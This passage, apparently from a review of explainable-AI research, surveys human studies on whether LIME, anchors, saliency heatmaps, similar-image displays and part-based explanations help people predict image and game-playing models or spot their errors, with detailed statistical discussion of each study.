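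LIME shows a reader the weights of its small linear model but not how close another input must be for those weights to apply. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a sentiment model. LIME correctly gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence with the phrase "not bad", but a reader who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would get the word's effect backwards.

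Their alternative is a rule called an anchor. In this example, the anchor is that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always output "positive". If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply and the reader knows to make no prediction from it. For a rule A that explains the output for an input x, they define

precision = the share of inputs satisfying A for which the model's output is the same as for x

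coverage = the share of all inputs that satisfy A

The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with at least 95% precision. It starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and tests the candidates on altered inputs. Precision is measured on these altered inputs, so it can differ from the precision on real ones.

The review model shows why raising a rule's precision tends to lower its coverage. Suppose again that each word appears in one review in ten, independently of the others. The rule "contains 'great'" covers 10% of reviews but is only about 91% precise, mostly because "dull" outweighs "great" when "funny" is absent. Requiring both "great" and "funny" raises precision to at least 99% but cuts coverage to 1%.

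Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME using simulated users, which were programs that applied an explanation of one prediction to new cases. They tried three types of model on three tables of personal records. One simulated user applied LIME's weights to every case. Another applied them only when they produced a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned so that its precision matched that of anchors. The results for a model made of 400 decision trees were typical:

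| What the model predicts | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME, applied to every case | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME with the tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income above $50,000 | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| rearrest after prison | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| a loan going bad | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Anchors were clearly more precise than LIME applied everywhere. When the two methods were equally precise, neither consistently had more coverage. Both versions of the LIME user are unrealistic. Real people might hesitate to apply an explanation to a very different case, but they couldn't tune a threshold by looking at the test answers, as the researchers did. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also ran a user study.

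The low coverage may matter more for prediction than the gap between the methods. An average anchor for the rearrest model applied to fewer than one case in twenty. Choosing the examples carefully raises coverage a great deal, and ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the cases. In the 2016 paper, which tested two complex models, the two best rules for each model covered 65% of cases for income and 81% for hospital readmission. These models were simple over much of their range, which suits anchors and makes the worst-case theorems less of a concern.

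Near the point where a model switches labels, anchors become too specific to be useful. For one man whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age bracket and occupation. Hardly anyone else would satisfy all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may give more insight in such a case, but with the risk that people will apply its explanation too widely.

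Günther and colleagues qualify the case for anchors. An anchor with perfect precision is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the output across a whole region, but one with 95% precision is not, because the exceptions could include every input that the person later asks about. Someone who applies a 95% precise rule to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution will still be right about 95% of the time, but can't be certain of any one answer.

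Coverage also affects whether outsiders can check explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider users who pool the outputs and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. These users need more queries when each explanation holds only in a tiny region, because few other inputs fall inside that region to test it. With many features, the number of queries can be extremely large.

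### What people have to bring themselves

All these results concern information about the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, point out that experiments measure people's knowledge of three things: the right answer, what the model will output, and whether the model is wrong. For a film review, these are what the reviewer meant, which label the model gives, and whether the two differ.

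How the three relate depends on the task. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects or sorting news by topic, people already know the right answers and the model imitates them, so people don't need an explanation to tell whether the model's output is wrong. In a discovery task, such as predicting rearrest or detecting fake hotel reviews, people don't reliably know the right answers, so they can't check the output this way.

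Chen and colleagues represent these relationships as diagrams of what depends on what, with an operation called "show" for revealing something to a person. They prove that an explanation can improve people's knowledge of the model when the model's output is hidden. But once people have seen the output, an explanation computed from the model alone can't improve their knowledge of the right answer or of the model's errors unless they have relevant intuitions of their own. This is because the output is assumed to be the model's best guess already, and the explanation adds no facts about the world.

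They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. From highlighting on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sport. But the alien can't judge whether the connection makes sense, so the highlighting doesn't help it spot the model's mistakes.

People have intuitions that the alien lacks. They may recognise that a feature is irrelevant, as when LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". They may also recognise that a feature is relevant but that the model counts it in the wrong direction, as when it treats more education as a sign of future crime. In both cases, people learn from the heatmap how the model uses a feature, and they have reason to expect an error because of what they already know.

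These intuitions can be wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" made a model more likely to label a review fake. The word was a useful clue because the fakes came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Someone who dismissed the word as a mistake would misjudge the model's reliability. If they also assumed that the model ignored it, they would predict its outputs badly. One psychological theory of how people read saliency maps starts from the premise that they assume a model reasons as they would.

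The positive half of Chen and colleagues' result has two limitations. It concerns an explanation of the same input whose output the person has to predict, so the explanation can help simply by leaking that output. It is also an upper limit, because it assumes a person who makes perfect use of the available information. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues discuss how people might build a global understanding over a series of cases, but experiments are still needed to show how much they would learn from each heatmap.

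In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition with 242 adults in the United States. Participants judged whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, after seeing the person's age and education, an invented model's prediction, and which of the two features had mattered more to that prediction. For 106 participants, the features were labeled "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real names. Someone who ignored the model and guessed that people with more education earned more would have agreed with the model on four of the eight cases.

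The experiment didn't test whether people could predict the model, because it measured their agreement with predictions they had already seen. It also had no group without explanations. But it did isolate one effect of the highlighting. Seventy participants saw real feature names and believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. They agreed with predictions that fitted those beliefs 90.71% of the time when the model highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age.

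## Experiments on predicting image models and game-playing agents

In most experiments on image models, people look at a photograph and try to predict the model's hidden output. Some researchers leave the heatmaps on screen while people predict, which risks leaking that output, and others remove them first.

### A model that answers questions about photographs

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tried both arrangements. They recruited 280 Mechanical Turk workers to predict the behaviour of a visual question-answering model, a network that takes a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. The model's behaviour had patterns that an attentive person might notice. It often responded only to the first few words of a question. When asked about the colour of a small object, it might name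 the main colour of the whole scene, even if the object wasn't in the photograph.

Each worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs. Some workers received feedback on each of their first 50 guesses, but nobody received any on the last 50, which were the test. Workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly in one version of the task and its exact answer in the other. For the exact-answer version, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, so a worker might have to predict what colour the model would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. Such a question has no true answer that could help the worker predict the model's.

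| | Will the model be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the same reply every time | 58.29% (always "right") | 31.43% (the model's usual answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Without feedback, people predicted the model's exact answer less accurately than they would have by always guessing its usual one, mostly because they didn't know which answers it used. Asked "What time is it?", the model would reply with something like "daytime" where a person might expect a clock time. Fifty rounds of feedback taught people this vocabulary. They then did 20 points better than always guessing the usual answer, so they must also have learned something about how the photograph affected the answer.

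Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added explanations. Some workers saw attention maps, which show how much weight the model's attention layers gave to each region of the photograph and each word of the question. Others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers left out. The researchers tried showing the explanations throughout the task with feedback, in the first half only with feedback, and in the second half only without feedback. None of these arrangements made a significant difference. This counts fairly strongly against the heatmaps, because in two of the three arrangements people could see them while predicting and could have benefited from leakage.

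The study could have missed a small benefit, because its 280 workers were split across two tasks with at least five conditions each, an average of 28 or fewer per condition. But groups of that size were large enough to detect the effect of feedback, which was 13 points on one task and 30 on the other.

The maps did contain some information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and features of the photograph. These networks learned from far more examples than the 50 that each worker saw, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusion about people from the networks' results. In a footnote, they say that they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

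Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, got a more favourable result by asking for a less specific prediction. People with little knowledge of AI watched one of two visual question-answering models and repeatedly ranked four types of question (about actions, attributes, objects and counts) by how well the model handled them. Everyone saw the model's five most likely answers and their probabilities, and half of the participants also saw attention maps. For one model, the correlation between people's final rankings and the true ranking was 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without. For the other, whose attention maps highlighted whole objects, it was 0.92 with maps and 0.61 without.

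Each of these four groups had only ten people. The true ranking was the same for both models, best on actions and worst on counting, yet the two groups without maps ended up 0.15 apart. So part of the larger gain may come from chance differences between the groups or in what they saw of the two models. Also, a person who has learned that a model counts badly still doesn't know what number it will give.

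### What a study of 64 people can detect

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) did find that heatmaps helped people predict a network's outputs. The 64 participants were not quite laypeople, since the researchers required a technical background and did not check how much anyone knew about machine learning. The network reports which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. Participants predicted whether it would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others.

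Beside each of these photographs, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training data, labelled with what the model had done: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph on which they had to predict the model's behaviour, so leakage wasn't a problem. Half of each group also saw the model's scores for the examples, which made no significant difference.

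People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and people without them 55.1%. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. To judge how much weight a gain of 5.6 points can bear, it helps to work out what a study of this size could have detected. For two groups of n people whose scores have a standard deviation of s points, the true gain that a study will detect four times out of five is about

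detectable gain = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. Here s was about 11 and n was 32, so the detectable gain is 2.8 × 11 × 0.25 = 7.7 points. The same reasoning gives the chances for other true gains:

| True gain from heatmaps | Chance that 32 people per group would reveal it | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
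|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% | 475 |
| 3 points | 19% | 211 |
| 5 points | 44% | 76 |
| 7.7 points | 80% | 32 |
| 10 points | 95% | 19 |

The 95% interval for the gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues observed runs from roughly zero to 11 points. A difference had to reach about 5.5 points to be significant, so if heatmaps really add 3 points, a study of this size can report a significant benefit only by overestimating it. The same table also gives reason for caution about null results, because a study with 30 people per group will usually fail to detect a gain of 3 points.

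Showing each person more photographs, like recruiting more people, would have made the results more precise. If someone has a 58% chance of getting each of 14 questions right, their score will vary by about 13 percentage points from luck alone, so most of the spread between participants could have come from having so few questions.

Participants were bad at predicting the model's mistakes. Across all participants, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections on average, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. Random guessing would give 50%. Alqaraawi and colleagues think people overestimated the model. Participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs.

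The paper's conclusion gives somewhat better figures for the model's mistakes, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently only for people who saw heatmaps. If so, people without heatmaps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and almost all the benefit came from photographs the model got wrong. That would be encouraging, but the study wasn't designed to separate the types of outcome. The test set had no photographs in which the model correctly reported no animal, so a person who predicted all 14 times that the model would report an animal would have scored 71%, well above either group.

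The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. For each photograph, participants listed features they thought the model was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a heatmap could mark, such as legs, tails and outlines. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background or the colours. Noticing a horse's legs in one photograph may not help people much in predicting the model's output for another horse standing at a different angle. The heatmap also doesn't show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden. Alqaraawi and colleagues also worry that heatmaps could draw attention away from properties like blur or poor contrast, which may affect the output but have no specific location to highlight.

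### Six methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, and their results for the same heatmap methods range from a large gain to none. They analysed answers from 723 of their 1,150 crowdworkers, excluding those who did badly in a practice session, misunderstood the instructions or missed a test image whose answer they could look up on the same screen. The results therefore describe laypeople who were paying attention, with about 30 in each condition.

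The three tasks differed in what people could discover about the model. The first model, which sorted huskies from wolves, had learned from biased photographs to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families by details like their veins and edges. The third was a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People had to predict whether it would call an animal a red fox or a kit fox. Colin and colleagues chose this pair because the model often confuses the two, which let them show equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

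The table below gives each group's average accuracy over the three rounds of testing. The number in brackets is the overall Utility score, the ratio to the group without heatmaps. An asterisk marks the methods that were significantly better than no heatmap.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the model | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
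| Gradients | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradients times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM heatmaps raised people's prediction accuracy by 21 points, far too much to be due to chance. After only five training photographs, people who had seen the heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the outputs, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen none. However, the task suited heatmaps unusually well. People expect a model to rely on the animal, so a patch of colour over the snow surprises them, and that patch is enough to show the whole rule.

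On the leaves, the gains were between 4 and 10 points, and plain gradients went from the bottom of the ranking to nearly the top. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse patches, which can mark a background well but can't pick out a vein. Gradients produce fine speckles, which can trace the edge of a leaf but look like noise over a field of snow. SmoothGrad, which averages out some of that noise, was the only method with a significant benefit on both tasks. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models. If it is right, people choosing a heatmap method would need to know roughly what the model relies on before seeing the heatmap.

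No method helped with the foxes. Five of the six did worse than no heatmap, and the sixth was level with it. Groups of 30 could miss a modest gain, but the six groups together averaged 56.7%, compared with 59.9% for the group without heatmaps. If people's scores varied about as much as in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −7.5 points to +1. Heatmaps may have been harmless here, but an average benefit of several points is unlikely.

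The second row of the table shows results for maps of visually striking regions, the control for closer attention. On the husky task, people who saw these maps did no better than people who saw none, while people with Grad-CAM did much better, so closer attention can't explain the gain. Colin and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The uninformative maps lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points on two tasks and raised it slightly on the third, and with 30 people per group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

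### Why the heatmaps failed on the foxes

A difference in faithfulness to the model does not appear to be the reason. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion test, which removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. By this measure, the heatmaps for the foxes were no less faithful than those for the other tasks. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the most faithful methods were among the least useful, although the overall relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was weak.

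This result is awkward for researchers, who commonly use the deletion test to choose the best heatmap method. But the comparison covers only six methods, which differ in many ways besides faithfulness, such as how blurry and cluttered their pictures are. The deletion test is also flawed, because its ranking depends on what replaces the deleted pixels and favours methods that use the same replacement internally. The comparison therefore can't show that making a given heatmap more accurate would not help people. Baer and colleagues later studied that question by changing only the accuracy.

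Colin and colleagues next considered whether some heatmaps are too complex for people to understand. They measured complexity by each heatmap's file size after JPEG compression, since simpler images compress to smaller files. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky task, but there was no clear pattern on the leaf task. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which features of that part mattered. On the husky task, knowing the location was enough, because snow and grass look nothing alike. On the fox task, a heatmap may mark the ears in both species. A person then knows that the ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their width, points or colour, and the ears of a red fox and a kit fox look much the same.

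To test this idea, they measured how similar the regions that each method marked in the two classes look, using a computer metric that approximates human judgements. Heatmaps helped less when the marked regions were more alike, and the correlation was strong. For the foxes, every method's regions were very similar. The hypothesis also fits the peaks and valleys in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Still, the image evidence comes from three tasks that differ in other ways. For example, only the fox model had no simple rule to find, so any kind of explanation might have failed on it. A stronger test would keep the model and task fixed, add the missing "what", and check whether people's predictions improve.

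### Showing similar images instead

One way to add information about the "what" is to show people other images that the model treats as similar. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues did this in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (2022), using a classifier that decided whether a photograph was about baseball. The 149 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and two-thirds had no experience with image classifiers. They predicted the classifier's output for three blocks of 20 photographs, with feedback after each one. While predicting in the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four photographs closest to the target in a map of the network's internal features.

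| Average correct out of 20 | Block 1 (no neighbours) | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With neighbours | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

By the last block, people who saw the neighbours averaged 1.5 more correct predictions out of 20 than people who didn't, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. They did best when most of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose, which suggests that they predicted whichever class was most common among the neighbours. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored 14. The group with neighbours scored only slightly more than that, and the other group never reached it.

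Seeing the photographs that the classifier treated as neighbours also apparently made some people worse at recognising baseball themselves. Before each prediction, people said whether they thought the photograph was about baseball. The group that would later see neighbours got 98.9% of these answers right in the first block. Once the neighbours appeared, its accuracy dropped to 92.4% and was then 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%.

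Glasgow and colleagues did not test heatmaps, so their gain can't be compared directly with the ones above. But it shows that people can learn to use extra information about an image model within 40 examples, even when the model has no bias as obvious as the snow bias.

### An agent that plays a game

Unlike a classifier, which handles each input separately, a game-playing agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and favour those that lead to a higher score. A heatmap can show which parts of the screen affected a decision, but the reason for the decision may be a reward expected several moves later.

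In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built a simple strategy game to compare two kinds of explanation. The agent controlled a tank and chose which object in one of four quadrants to attack. It gained points by damaging enemy forts and lost points when friendly objects were harmed. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and the researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI.

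Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. For each decision, they saw the state of the game and clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack. They then saw what it did, together with whatever explanation their group received. They had to predict from what they remembered of earlier explanations, so an explanation could not leak the decision it explained.

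One group saw saliency maps. To make these, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and recorded how much the agent's expected score changed. The more a property affected the score, the brighter the object appeared in the map for that property. A second group saw reward bars, which split the expected score for each possible attack into six parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

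None of the four groups predicted best overall. Each was the most accurate at several decisions, and none clearly improved during the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could not raise accuracy much. At four others, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decisions, people with neither explanation were the most accurate and people with both were the least accurate.

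Anderson and colleagues attribute this last result to overload. At one of these decisions, a participant with no explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to weigh the agent's own health, friend or enemy status, and the health of the targets. People with both explanations also felt more rushed than would be expected from the separate effects of the maps and the bars. They saw a row of saliency maps for each possible attack, while the saliency group saw only one row.

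The reward bars did seem to help people predict one odd behavior. The agent attacked enemy tanks only when there was nothing else to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. A person could work out from the bars that none of the six kinds of reward was for tanks, and the two groups who saw the bars were the most accurate at predicting all three decisions with an enemy tank. A saliency map could show how sensitive the agent was to the tank, but not that attacking it earned nothing.

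At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars had a clear effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't. The same comparison for the saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

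The explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent without reliably improving their predictions. One reason may be that a quarter of the marks for descriptions were for writing that the agent tried to maximise its score. This is almost explicit in the reward bars, but it isn't enough to predict which fort the agent will attack. Another reason is that the bars changed how people made their predictions. Those who saw them often tried to imagine the next set of bars, and people who saw only the bars paid less attention to the state of the game than any other group.

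A later experiment, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, instead of predicting its next move. The goals included eating dots and losing a life. With a saliency method called SARFA, people were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and they consistently mistook one goal for another. A plain description of the agent's best next action did little better, at 28.7%. Both explanations were mainly about the next action, and agents with different goals may often make the same next move. The low score is therefore stronger evidence that a heatmap of one decision reveals little about an agent's goal than that it describes the decision badly.

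### Human tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether to leave explanations on screen during the test. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses much the same design as Colin and colleagues. The explanations disappear before the test, though participants can still look back at the training examples, and a control group never sees explanations. Participants are told to concentrate on the model's behaviour, not on what they consider correct.

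*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) keeps the explanations visible during the test but hides the model's output. The model assigns one of seven emotions to a photograph of a face. Separate groups see LIME, SHAP or saliency-map explanations, or explanations based on facial action units, the small muscle movements that make up an expression. A control group sees no explanations. The test uses 28 photographs, and participants could guess "happy" simply because the explanation highlights the mouth.

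Some tests are meant to measure whether people can use an explanation while looking at it. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people saw situations from the game Ms Pac-Man, together with the decision tree that chose the moves, and had to work out the tree's next move. This comes close to Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, because the tree is the model and anyone who follows its branches correctly will get the right answer. A heatmap doesn't contain the model's rule, so a high score with a visible heatmap would mean something different from a high score with a visible tree.

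Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison involving heatmaps in *Keeping Parts Honest*. They study image models that explain an output by scoring each part of the object, such as a bird's head or wing. In many of these models, the wing's score also depends on the rest of the photograph, because the network mixes information between regions before scoring them. Their own model processes each part separately and adds up scores for single parts and pairs of parts, so once it has divided the bird into parts, the wing's score depends only on the wing's pixels.

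In a pilot study, 33 people saw explanations from this model, two other part-based models and Grad-CAM. Participants needed no experience with AI. In one task, they saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each showing the evidence for a different, unnamed species. They picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species, and the researchers counted the choice as a correct simulation if it matched the model's output.

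| Explanation | Choices that matched the model's output | Agreement between a part's claimed and actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tomczyk and colleagues' part graph | 51.5% | 0.94 |
| ProtoViT (matching squares in two photographs) | 46.5% | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | not measured |
| PDiscoFormer (coloured parts and a heatmap) | 33.3% | 0.34 |

The last column measures faithfulness as the correlation between the importance an explanation gives each part and the change in the model's score when that part is removed. Tomczyk and colleagues take the results as a sign that faithful explanations make a model easier to anticipate. The winner fits that view, but the rest of the table doesn't. ProtoViT came second with the least faithful explanations of the three part-based models, and PDiscoFormer came last with more faithful ones. The top two both show matching regions from another photograph,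 so people can compare one bird with another. This may supply some of the "what" that Colin and colleagues found missing from heatmaps.

The 13-point gap between the part graph and Grad-CAM is also uncertain. Each figure rests on 99 answers, so the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. The pilot had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM helped at all. The explanations stayed in view, and one of the four showed the evidence for the class the model had chosen, so people could match the model just by picking the evidence that looked strongest. The instructions asked for the true species and warned that the model might be wrong, so nobody was trying to predict the model. A person who gave the right species when the model was wrong was counted as having failed to simulate it.

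## Experiments on spotting a model's errors and biases

Judging whether a model is wrong takes different knowledge from predicting its output. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. A birdwatcher can see that the label is wrong without knowing anything about the classifier. Someone who has noticed that the classifier calls almost every colourful bird a lorikeet can predict the label, but can't tell that it is wrong without knowing the two birds.

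As Chen and colleagues argued, people who have seen a model's output can use a heatmap to find errors only if they combine it with something they already know, such as the fact that snow is not part of a wolf. Deciding whether a model is biased, or which of two models is better, is even harder because people have to draw a conclusion about many inputs from the few they have seen.

### Guessing which mistake a model made

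Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested forward simulation only on a model's errors. They showed 150 Mechanical Turk workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, along with the true labels. The workers knew the classifier was wrong and had to pick the label they thought it had given from five options. These were the label it had given and four drawn at random from its 1,000 labels.

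Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a SmoothGrad heatmap, and three masks that showed only the 20%, 40% or 50% of the image that mattered most to the output. The maps stayed on screen, so people could have benefited from leakage, but accuracy was lower with the maps than without them, at 73% versus 81% in the first experiment and 63% versus 73% in the second.

The two experiments have different weaknesses. The first used a different set of 100 photographs for each condition, though 36 of the 45 workers took part in both conditions. Its gap could be due to one set being harder. The second used the same 200 photographs in both conditions but different workers, so its gap could be due to one group being less able. It would be a coincidence if both explanations were true.

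Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the apparent cause of the error. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the photograph | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
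| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "true" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Lookalike cases account for almost all of the overall drop. Without maps, a person can usually solve them by choosing the option that most resembles the object in the photograph. This takes no knowledge of the classifier and is easy because the alternatives are random. The maps may have distracted people from this strategy without giving them a better one.

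The result for surroundings is more surprising. In one of these errors, the model labeled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain", and a heatmap that marks the bathroom ought to help with that. But only 18 photographs had errors of this kind. Shen and Huang also point out that five maps on one page may have interfered with each other, so a single heatmap might have done less harm.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

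In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people both whether a model was right and what it had predicted. They recruited 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each of 19 studies, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Two of the four kinds of explanation were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual terms of the sum. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, matched parts of the photograph with patches from training images. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that nobody could answer from their own knowledge of birds or everyday objects.

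In the first task, people saw one output with its explanation and judged whether the output was correct. Those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds accepted 72.4% of the correct outputs, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On an equal mix of the two, they would have been right (72.4 + 32.8) ÷ 2 = 52.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. ProtoPNet did best on the birds, at 59.8% by the same calculation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people tended to believe an output once they had seen an explanation for it.

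In a second task, people saw four heatmaps of the same bird, each showing the evidence for a different class. They had to say which class was correct and which one the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

| | Grad-CAM, model right | Grad-CAM, model wrong | BagNet, model right | BagNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
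| Which class did the model choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice more than twice as often as chance, but they identified the correct class no better than chance. A heatmap can therefore show people a model's output without showing them that it is wrong, so tests of predicting outputs and tests of spotting errors are poor substitutes for each other.

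People had a different difficulty with BagNet, which always chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Anyone who could add up the colours by eye would have identified its choice almost every time, but people did so for only half of the correct outputs and 30% of the incorrect ones. The heatmaps for the leading classes looked too similar for people to see which total was higher, so it was of little use to them that the totals matched the model's scores.

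HIVE had no group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, that group would have had no basis for answering. It therefore measures how much people could learn from the explanations alone, not whether heatmaps help someone who can also see the label. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores that ProtoPNet and similar models use and grouped their patches by class, which is not how these models work. This objection doesn't apply to the heatmaps.

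Participants valued the explanations more than their scores justified. On average, they said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Heatmaps against similar photographs

Outside such experiments, people usually see the label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Before each question, all participants saw a definition of the label and three typical photographs of that class. Half worked with ImageNet, which covers many everyday objects, and half with 120 breeds of dog.

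Each person was in one of five groups. The first group got no further help. The second saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, and the third saw heatmaps made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that is enough to keep the model's score high. The fourth saw a map of the most eye-catching object, computed without the classifier. The fifth saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the input in the network's internal features.

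| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made almost no difference. People shown similar photographs did best, significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The similar photographs showed real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Grad-CAM tends to mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so its heatmap gave people nothing to compare with the bird.

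On the dog images, people did significantly worse when shown either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. Laypeople can't easily distinguish a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so three photographs of the wrong breed can seem to confirm the model's wrong answer.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of test images. The classifier labeled a third of them correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The rest were adversarial, meaning that Nguyen and colleagues had altered them almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, and no group scored that high on the dog images.

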